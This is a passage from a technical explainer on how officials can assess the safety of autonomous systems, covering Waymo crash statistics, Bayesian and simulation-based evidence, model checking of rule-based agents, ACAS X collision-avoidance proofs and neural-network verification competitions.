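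Together these comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. That average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The Waymo cities also get little or no snow. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, though airbags open in empty cars too. Most other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers them by comparing the mix of crash types instead, which does not show how often they crash.

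Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's Phoenix operation, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. This death counts because the human death rate also includes deaths in which the driver was not at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

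All this evidence came after approval. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public there. An official at that time had to rely on other evidence, including the more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and 10 billion in simulation that Zhao and colleagues mention. Operating experience is therefore most useful for deciding whether to continue or expand a service, and the decision to begin one needs other support.

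### Adding prior evidence

An official usually knows something about a system before its trial, unlike Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who began with no strong view. Engineers may have analysed the robot's scanner and brakes and proved part of the software correct. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The official starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as results come in. With few or no failures, however, the revised probabilities depend heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

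The conservative Bayesian inference of Zhao and colleagues requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that this robot has at most one harmful contact in 10 million hours". The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable conclusion.

After a clean record, the least favourable prior contains only two failure rates. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence, ε the rate that the engineers aimed for, and p the higher rate that the plant will tolerate. The prior gives probability θ to a robot that only just achieves ε, and the remaining probability to one that is barely worse than p and therefore hard to expose. After T clean hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

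θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

(Zhao and colleagues count miles, but at such low rates the calculation is practically the same.) If p is one contact per million hours and ε one per 10 million, the robot needs this many clean hours to reach 95%:

| Prior confidence | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is already 95% confident does not need the trial, and one who is 90% confident gains almost nothing from a short one, since 2,000 hours without a failure raise their confidence only to 90.02%. The final confidence therefore depends nearly entirely on the evidence behind the initial 90%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount, which is true if someone can justify that confidence.

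Zhao and colleagues suggest finding out how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. They also suggest basing confidence on a simple safety subsystem that does not depend on machine learning. The robot's scanner suits this advice quite well, but the camera software does not, and a manufacturer building its first robot has no earlier systems to count.

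The method can also be severe when something goes wrong. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no robot of this type could average fewer than one contact per billion hours. If one contact then occurs during the 0.83 million hours, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 2%, because under the least favourable prior a good robot would hardly ever have had that contact. Few people would lose that much confidence, but the assessor cannot guarantee a higher figure without a better-supported prior.

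Poor records can also undermine a safety claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider logs that show when a classifier failed but not how. Such a log for the robot's camera would not distinguish stopping for a coat from missing a worker. The paper shows that trying to be careful by assuming the worst about unlabelled errors can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Labelling the errors takes work, because a safe result does not show that braking was necessary. If the robot brakes and nobody is hurt, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked.

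### Simulating the rare cases

Simulated testing costs little, and engineers can leave out uneventful hours. In importance sampling, they simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, then give each result less weight to correct for this.

Suppose that a worker steps out close in front of the robot in one meeting out of 10,000, and that all harmful contacts happen this way. The engineers stage the situation in half of their simulated meetings, 5,000 times its real frequency, so each contact counts as 1/5,000 of a contact. If 100,000 simulated meetings produce 50 contacts, the estimated risk is

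50 × (1/5,000) / 100,000 = 1 in 10 million meetings.

Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million meetings to produce as many contacts. But the estimate depends on the figure of one in 10,000 being right. If workers step out once in every 1,000 meetings instead, the risk is ten times higher and uses up the plant's whole limit. If some contacts happen in a way that the simulator cannot represent, reweighting will not reveal them. Salako and Muhammad note that methods for accelerating rare events typically need either a validated simulation model or detailed data and fully specified priors.

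Waymo uses simulation to address the shortage of evidence on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the fatal mistakes that people make, but it cannot show whether the software makes fatal mistakes of its own, since the sample contains only crashes that people had. In 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path, and a sample of ordinary human crashes might well contain nothing like that.

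A simulator can reasonably stand in for the real world when engineers have compared its predictions with physical trials, including some in which the machine failed, and when the simulated conditions stay close to those in the trials. It should run the same software as the machine and take the frequency of each situation from records of the real site. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones for inspecting underground mines, which used both laboratory experiments and a simulator with tunnels, obstacles and people. This combination is sensible because laboratory experiments can show whether the drone flies as the simulator predicts, and engineers can use the simulator to test encounters with people without risking injury.

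### Updates, new sites and adversaries

The formula for clean hours assumes that neither the machine nor its operating conditions change, so strictly speaking, a robot with new software has no clean hours. Discarding its whole history would usually be too harsh, because most updates are meant to improve the system, but an update can also introduce a fault. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by giving the system one failure rate before the change and another after it, and asking the assessor how the two are likely to be related. An assessor could reasonably carry over more of the record if the update changed only the robot's camera software and left the scanner and brakes alone.

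Developers of driverless cars often record how many miles a car travels between takeovers by a human driver, and this distance tends to grow. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating the trend useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. Takeovers are not accidents, and they may become rarer because drivers have come to trust the car.

Waymo's record combines many software releases. Waymo says that separating them would leave too little data for each, and that it assesses every release by other means before using it. A fleet of this size can still discover a bad release fairly quickly. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Waymo's cars together drive millions of miles a week, so this would take a few weeks. The plant's 100 robots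 need 3.4 years, so if their software changes every few months, no version will be in use long enough to complete the test.

Similar doubts arise when a system moves to a new site. Waymo stopped its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, *Data* reports, although the regulator's records showed no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. Millions of miles on city streets had evidently not shown whether the cars could handle construction sites on freeways. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, or to other companies.

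One response is to expand in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with little exposure and extends it as safe operation accumulates, using conservative Bayesian inference to predict how likely the next period is to pass without failure. The plant could run two robots in its widest aisles before buying the other 98. Some risk remains at every stage, and the people exposed to it should know they are part of the trial.

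Staging does not help much against an adversary. A failure rate is an average over situations that arise by chance, but an adversary can choose the situation. Suppose the robot's scanner misses a worker only when they carry a polished metal sheet at a certain angle, which happens by chance in one meeting out of 10 million. The robot could pass every test described here, yet a saboteur who learned this could make it fail at every meeting. The official would therefore want to know how hard skilled people had tried to find such a weakness, and whether they had been allowed to try any method.

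## Proving what a decision-making agent will choose

A robot with perfect sensors can still hurt someone if its software makes a bad choice. A trial reveals such a fault only if the events that trigger it happen in the right order during the trial. If engineers write the decisions as explicit rules, however, a computer can check every order of events that could change the decision.

### A separate program for the decisions

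In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) recommend dividing an autonomous system in two. Control software handles continuous quantities such as speed and steering, while a small, readable program (the agent) makes the high-level choices, such as where to go next and when to wait. Engineers then prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

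Engineers would normally try to prove that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, which is a weaker claim because the agent may be mistaken. One of their reasons is that nobody can model the real world exactly, so a proof about the world rests on assumptions hidden in a model that an official may never read. Another is that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so a natural question is whether it would make the same decision as that person, given the same information.

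*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies the idea to the design of a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. The agent chooses the rover's route, and machine learning does only narrow jobs such as classifying images. An inspector could ask why the rover cannot go to a certain point, and the agent would internally try out an instruction to go there and report which rule prevents it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, but the example shows why an official might want readable decisions even without a proof.

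### Plans for the inspection robot

The usual design for such a program is the belief–desire–intention agent. Its beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings, and they may be false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The names come from psychology, but the beliefs, desires and intentions are lists in the computer's memory that an engineer can print out.

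The programmer supplies plans. In the general form that *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives, a plan has a goal, some guards (conditions that must hold, typically beliefs) and a sequence of actions. In Gwendolen, the language that Dennis and colleagues use, gaining or losing a belief can also trigger a plan. A first attempt for the inspection robot might be:

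| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: pump inspected | Not waiting, not at the pump | Drive towards the pump |
| 2 | Goal: pump inspected | Not waiting, at the pump | Photograph the pump, believe it inspected |
| 3 | New belief: person ahead | None | Stop, believe "waiting", ask the operator |
| 4 | New belief: operator has overridden the camera | Waiting | Drop the belief "waiting" |

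The agent keeps trying the plans for a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal, so once plan 4 ends the wait, plan 1 starts the robot moving again. The scanner's brake does not appear in the table because it works separately and the agent cannot release it.

### Searching every state

A state is one combination of the agent's beliefs. This agent has four relevant beliefs (person ahead, waiting, at the pump, pump inspected), each present or absent, so there are at most 16 states. A transition is a step from one state to another, which happens when information arrives or the agent acts. If several things could happen next, the state has several transitions.

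The plant requires the robot to inspect every pump on its list eventually. In terms of beliefs, the property is that the agent eventually believes it has inspected the pump. A model checker then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from the initial state, in which the robot is driving and nobody is ahead.
2. It follows every transition from there, then every transition from each new state, and keeps a record so that it never explores a state twice.
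3. If the property says "always", it looks for a state that breaks the property. If the property says "eventually", it looks for a loop that the robot could follow forever without the event happening.
4. It either prints the offending path, called a counterexample, or runs out of new states, in which case the property holds.

The first counterexample here is a worker who stands in front of the robot forever. That is hardly the robot's fault, so the engineer adds two assumptions: the way ahead eventually clears and stays clear, and a robot driving along a clear path eventually reaches the pump. The next search finds a real fault:

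- The robot is driving and nobody is ahead.
- The camera detects a person, so the robot stops, waits and asks the operator.
- The person walks away, but the robot is still waiting.
- Nothing else happens, and the robot stays in this state forever.

Only plan 4 can end the wait, and it needs an answer from the operator. During a trial with an attentive operator, the robot would always have moved on. The missing plan is:

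| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Belief removed: person ahead | Waiting | Drop the belief "waiting" |

The search now finds no violation if each plan finishes before the next begins. But the new plan makes a more dangerous sequence possible. The robot stops for a coat on a hook and asks the operator what to do. The camera then stops misclassifying the coat, so the robot drives on without waiting for the answer. It next stops for a worker, and the operator's late answer about the coat sends it forward again.

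The checker would not report this sequence because any override satisfies the requirement to wait, so the fault is in the specification. If the engineer instead requires that the override answer the current question, the checker will find the sequence. To prevent it, the agent can number its questions and ignore answers to earlier ones.

Suppose this sequence follows one in every 10,000 requests to the operator. The robot makes one request every ten operating hours, so the sequence occurs once in 100,000 hours, and a trial of 2,000 hours has a 2% chance of revealing it. In a fleet of 100 robots, it would occur about every six weeks. The scanner should still apply the brake, but it would be the only protection left.

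### Checking the program that will run

Most model checkers examine a handwritten model, which may differ from the real software. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this problem by checking the agent's actual program.

Gwendolen programs run on an interpreter written in Java, and Java programs run on a virtual machine, software that carries out their instructions. AJPF uses a special virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different continuation. The engineers replace the outside world with a short program that picks a random set of perceptions whenever the agent acts, and AJPF explores every possible result of each random choice. This all happens before deployment, so it does not slow the working robot, as Luckcuck and colleagues note. *Safe-ROS* also uses AJPF, to check an agent whose only job is to keep a robot within its safety requirements.

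Dennis and colleagues tried AJPF on software for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite had to reach its assigned position and switch fuel lines if a thruster broke. On a laptop, the checks gave these results:

| What the team checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches its position if no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
| It does so even if one particular thruster breaks and is repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
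| It reaches its position or believes that a thruster is broken, when any of three may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A lead satellite gets four others into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader changes the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

(Each property also assumes that some other part of the system works, for example that the navigation software produces a plan when the agent requests one.)

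The original developers had not written the code with verification in mind, and they had already tested it in simulation and on physical hardware. AJPF still exposed gaps, which the team filled with new plans. In one case, a satellite received a report of another broken thruster after it had abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired reported a fault again. The inspection robot's missing plan is a similar gap, because it also involves information changing at an awkward moment. This is good evidence that the search can find faults that testing misses, although Dennis and colleagues do not compare the effort it takes with that of further testing.

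### Checking several agents

Dennis and colleagues checked the lead satellite separately from its followers, using the followers' code to determine which messages the leader could receive. To keep the search manageable, they left out the message that a follower had given up because of a broken thruster, and they assumed that each follower would eventually report that it was in position. Checking agents one at a time keeps each search small, and engineers can combine the results by ordinary logical deduction. The team explicitly excluded corrupted messages and malicious senders, so a plant operator worried about sabotage would need more than this.

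MCMAS is a model checker that searches the combined behavior of several agents. *Logic Column 19* (2007) explains that the user lists each agent's possible states and actions, along with a protocol that determines which actions it may take in each state. The user also supplies rules that determine the agent's next state for each combination of all the agents' actions. Engineers could model two robots that share a narrow aisle in a plant and check that neither enters unless it knows that the other has left. In MCMAS, an agent knows something if it is true in every reachable state that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Anything an agent knows in this sense is true within the model, whereas a belief–desire–intention agent can hold false beliefs.

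MCMAS does not store states one by one. It encodes large sets of them in compact diagrams, and *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) puts the capacity of such tools at around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. AJPF's largest satellite check had 16,609, but the figures are not directly comparable, because AJPF runs real code for every step and MCMAS works on a simplified description. (Dennis and colleagues have experimented with using AJPF to extract a model from the code and passing it to MCMAS, which would combine some of the advantages of both.)

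The compact diagrams can also become too large, and *MCMAS-SLK* (2014), which extends MCMAS to questions about strategies, identifies their size as the main obstacle to better performance. On a test in which several processes compete for a shared resource, *ATL*AS* (2025) ran up to 10,000 times faster than another extension of MCMAS, though the older tool handles a more general logic.

### When time and distance are continuous

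A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so no program can check them all. A hybrid system alternates between discrete decisions, such as braking, and continuous motion. To prove something about such a system, engineers look for an invariant, a statement that stays true however the system moves.

Take the inspection robot and a stationary pallet. Let d be the distance between them, v the robot's speed and b its braking, which is 1.5 m/s². The robot can stop in time if

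d ≥ v²/(2b).

While the robot brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The right-hand side also shrinks at the rate v, because the speed falls at the rate b. If the inequality holds when braking begins, it therefore holds until the robot stops, when v is zero and d cannot be negative. This short argument covers every speed and distance. At full speed this distance is 0.75 m, and the delay adds 0.45 m, so the controller must act while the pallet is at least 1.2 m away. (The 3.28 m for a worker also allows for the worker's own walking.)

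Real systems need much longer proofs. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems that splits a large system into parts and proves properties of each. It can do much of this automatically, but Dennis and colleagues observe that such proofs generally take a long time and need highly skilled users.

Proofs about an agent's decisions and proofs about a vehicle's motion can support each other. Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that cars do not collide if they accelerate only when they are a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues later wrote a cruise control agent that also tried to reach the speed limit and follow the rules on overtaking. They used AJPF to show that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, so its additional goals do not make it break the rule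 on which the motion proof depends. The combined result still depends on the car calculating the safe distance correctly.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The FAA developed ACAS X to warn pilots of an imminent collision and advise them to change or maintain their vertical speed, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It aims to prevent another aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system uses a table of scores that the developers computed in advance to choose its advice.

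Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain why nobody can verify this table directly. It has 29,212,664 regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Researchers therefore work out safe regions. For each piece of advice, they find the positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid the other one. The theorem in the earlier proofs, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates it, has the form:

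if the aircraft start in a safe region, and each new piece of advice is safe when the system issues it, then they never collide, however often the cycle repeats.

The theorem covers every permitted way of following the advice, including climbing faster than necessary, but it assumes that the pilot follows the advice. The specification of ACAS X allows five seconds before the pilot responds to a typical first advisory, and then assumes a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of g. The assumption that pilots follow the advice can fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the advice to climb from ACAS X's predecessor.

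The theorem also does not prove that the real table always gives safe advice, so someone has to compare the table with the safe regions. The earlier researchers, led by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, did this for one version and reported cases in which the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. These cases do not necessarily lead to a collision, because the system may be able to correct its advice a few seconds later, but developers can use them to identify which entries of the enormous table to examine.

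The earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, which may not be true if its pilot is also trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They identified conditions under which the first pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, even if the second makes the worst possible choices. The second aircraft's vertical acceleration must stay below a known limit, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. This result covers many more encounters, but it does not ensure that the pilot will find the safe manoeuvre.

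### False beliefs and wrong models

Proof adds to testing by covering every choice an agent can make in the situations its engineers have modelled, including sequences of events too rare to appear in any trial. It does not show whether the agent's beliefs are true or whether the real world behaves like the model.

If the camera misses a kneeling worker, the agent believes that nobody is ahead and drives on, as its plans require. The theorem about its choices is still true. If the camera makes this mistake in one meeting out of 1,000, it will happen about 1,000 times in a million operating hours. The plant's limit is one harmful contact in that time, so the scanner or the worker has to prevent the other 999. As with the garage door, proving more about the agent's choices would not change these numbers.

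Dennis and colleagues accept this, and say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects in the world. This is reasonable if someone else proves or measures the accuracy of the system's beliefs. The distinction can also help after an accident, because investigators can ask whether the robot acted on bad information or chose badly with good information. But a developer could easily exploit the distinction, because an agent that cannot represent a forklift truck will never believe that it is about to hit one. The official should therefore ask for the list of beliefs the agent can hold and compare it with the hazard analysis.

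The model of the agent's inputs can err by including too many situations or too few. AJPF tries every combination of the listed perceptions, even absurd ones such as a cruise-control driver braking and accelerating at the same time. This is mostly a strength, since a faulty sensor might report exactly that. The satellite team, by contrast, assumed that the agent reasons instantly and that its information changes only when it acts. A check with the same assumption would not cover a worker stepping out while the inspection robot's agent is still choosing a plan. Luckcuck calls the difference between a model of the environment and the environment itself the "reality gap", and he considers the environment probably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

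The number of states is a more practical limit. Each additional yes-or-no belief can double it, so an agent that tracks whether it has inspected each of 40 pumps could have about 1.1 trillion combinations of those beliefs alone. In the satellite work, Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite recovers from a failure of one thruster, but when they tried to include the other two, the model became too large to build in a reasonable time. They call their technology "very *slow*". Doubling a computer's speed makes up for only about one more belief.

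Teams of unlimited size are also difficult to verify, because checking three robots does not prove anything about four, and nobody can check every number of robots one by one. In general the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the correct answer for every such system. Researchers have found methods for particular kinds of team. The plant could also avoid the problem by limiting the number of robots per aisle, if the limit is small enough to check.

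### Narrowing the gap

Engineers can compare a proof with other evidence about the same behaviour. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot hands table legs to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The team used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and results from each helped to correct the models or requirements of the others. For example, if people in an experiment take the leg without looking at it, a model that assumes they look is wrong. Farrell and colleagues say it remains unclear how to turn agreement between such methods into an overall level of confidence.

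Engineers can also check some assumptions while the system runs. The proof for the inspection robot assumes that driving along a clear path leads to the pump, so a timer could raise an alarm if the robot has driven for ten minutes without arriving. The assumption that the camera is right is much harder to check because it requires a second source of information, which the scanner provides only at short range.

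Another approach is to restrict the agent to make verification easier. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) proposes an agent with a limited set of instructions, whose decisions form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state fixes the probability of each possible next state. The model checker PRISM can then calculate how likely the agent is to reach a bad state. Engineers could include sensor errors in this calculation, which Dennis and colleagues also want to do. However, the main theorem assumes that the agent's sensory events and the results of its actions are statistically independent. Steam that obscured the view of both the camera and the scanner would break this assumption, so the calculated risk might be too low.

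Restricting the design also has drawbacks. Luckcuck points out that people have to write down the knowledge a rule-based program needs, and that some problems are hard to express as rules. The robot can easily use rules to choose the next pump, but it needs a trained neural network to recognise a worker in a picture, because that task is hard to express as rules. A proof about the robot's plans cannot show how often the network will be wrong.

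## Proving bounds on neural networks

The inspection robot's camera software detects workers with a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that someone wrote. A training procedure adjusted the weights until the network's answers matched labelled examples. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network is a very long formula, and engineers can prove statements about it. They usually prove that every input in a given region yields an output within given limits. Testing cannot establish this, because even a small region contains far too many inputs to try.

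### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.2)

y = h₁ + h₂

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose y controls a brake and the engineer must show that y is at least 0.15 throughout the region.

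The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so h₁ is at least 0.1. The difference x₂ − 0.2 may be negative, so the engineer knows only that h₂ is at least 0. Together these bounds give y ≥ 0.1, which is not enough.

The network may still meet the requirement. For h₁ to be as low as 0.1, x₂ has to be 0.3, but for h₂ to be 0, x₂ has to be 0.2 or less, so no input does both. The intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂.

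To recover it, the engineer keeps the formulas instead of replacing them with numbers, and splits the region at x₂ = 0.2, where the second ReLU bends:

- If x₂ ≤ 0.2, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.
- If x₂ ≥ 0.2, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − 0.2) = x₁ − 0.2, which is also at least 0.2.

So y is at least 0.2 everywhere, and the requirement holds. The proof works because x₂ cancels. Splitting alone would not have been enough, since intervals still give a lower bound of only 0.1 in the second half.

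Most leading verification tools use branch and bound, which alternates between these two steps. They compute bounds, and if the bounds are too loose, they split the problem and compute again. They also try to avoid splitting by replacing a ReLU with a straight line that lies below it. Here h₂ is never less than x₂ − 0.2, which gives y ≥ x₁ − 0.2 ≥ 0.2 without any split. The bound h₂ ≥ 0 is also valid but gives only y ≥ 0.1, so good tools search for the best line. In larger networks, even the best lines usually give bounds that are too loose, and the tool has to split.

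### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states. For 300 ReLUs, this is about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input violates a requirement is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions.

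Such a puzzle is a list of clauses like "a or b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

Verifying a ReLU network can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether some choice of true or false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three terms to be true. With true as 1 and false as 0, a network can compute a clause with terms a, b and c as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The term "not x" is 1 − x, and a few more ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The clause values add up to the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied, so checking whether the network's output can reach that number solves the puzzle. A method that verified every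 network quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This applies to the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier to verify.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets intermediate values break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other ReLUs. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the algorithm often needed no further splits. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

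The team tried it on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which advises turns. Its table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers had trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), and it scores five possible pieces of advice, one of which is "clear of conflict". Among the results were these:

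- When the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved two properties of this kind, each on 42 networks.
- When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, taking 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four.
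- Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested.
- In one network, an input produced advice that was inconsistent with the original table. The developers were to correct this by retraining.

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may well be right, but an official should want to see the reasoning, as with the debris-removal gripper whose force requirement changed after it failed.

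These proofs also cover only the networks' advice, and advice that is good at each moment can still fail to prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with the safe regions that other researchers had worked out for ACAS X. They also acknowledge that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its answers are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

### The 2026 verification competition

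Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

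| Problem set | Weights per network | What must hold | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes do not change the class | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | The same | 36 of 45 |
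| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The same, for one pixel up to all of them | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Three tools solved each ACAS Xu problem within 116 seconds, including those Reluplex had not solved, although they ran on much better hardware. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers were harder to verify than VGGNet-16 despite being far smaller.

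The 94% is partly due to SafeNLP, which has very small networks and supplies nearly a third of the problems. Without those problems, the share is 91%. Participants vote on which problem sets enter the main track, and the designers of some sets removed images that were too easy. On traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any network safe against the changes tested.

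The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner for one. They accept a result that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, and no other tool refuted any of them. ACT may be better at these networks, but it received ten penalties elsewhere, and a false proof would have been hard to expose here because the designers of this set had removed most images with known counterexamples.

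Rounding also causes trouble. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the limit can violate a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that can be checked separately. An official would have good reason to want this too. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, received no penalties, but its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It would matter much less who or what wrote a verifier if its proofs could be checked.

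### A network inside its control loop

A robot can hit a wall even when every command from its network is within limits. To rule this out, engineers analyse the network together with the machine it controls. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's commands over that set, work out where the machine could be a moment later, and repeat.

Suppose the inspection robot is approaching a pallet between 2.0 and 2.2 m away, and the network that sets its speed provably commands between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, the distance is between 2.0 − 0.11 = 1.89 m and 2.2 − 0.09 = 2.11 m. The range has grown from 20 cm to 22 cm, and it will keep growing with each step until it includes a collision. But if the network commands 0.9 m/s at 2.0 m, rising steadily to 1.1 m/s at 2.2 m, the true range is 1.91 to 2.09 m and is shrinking. The interval calculation again leaves out a dependency,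 here between distance and speed. Tools such as CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reduce this error by using shapes that represent how quantities vary together.

Such an analysis normally covers a limited time. An invariant, like the braking inequality for the robot and the pallet, avoids this limit, and developers can train a second network to act as one. The verifier then has to show that every state the second network accepts is safe and leads only to other accepted states. The 2026 competition had 12 such problems, for systems described by two to six quantities, and three tools solved them all, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Another set concerned the stability of a flying quadrotor, but it replaced the quadrotor's physics with a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor, so the proofs apply only to the imitation.

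The real sea makes the problem much harder. Farrell and colleagues describe a low-cost underwater vehicle, a BlueROV, from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It has to follow a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. It has no GPS, its sonar updates slowly, and currents push it about in ways its designers can only partly model. Neural networks label the parts of each sonar image, and other software plans and steers.

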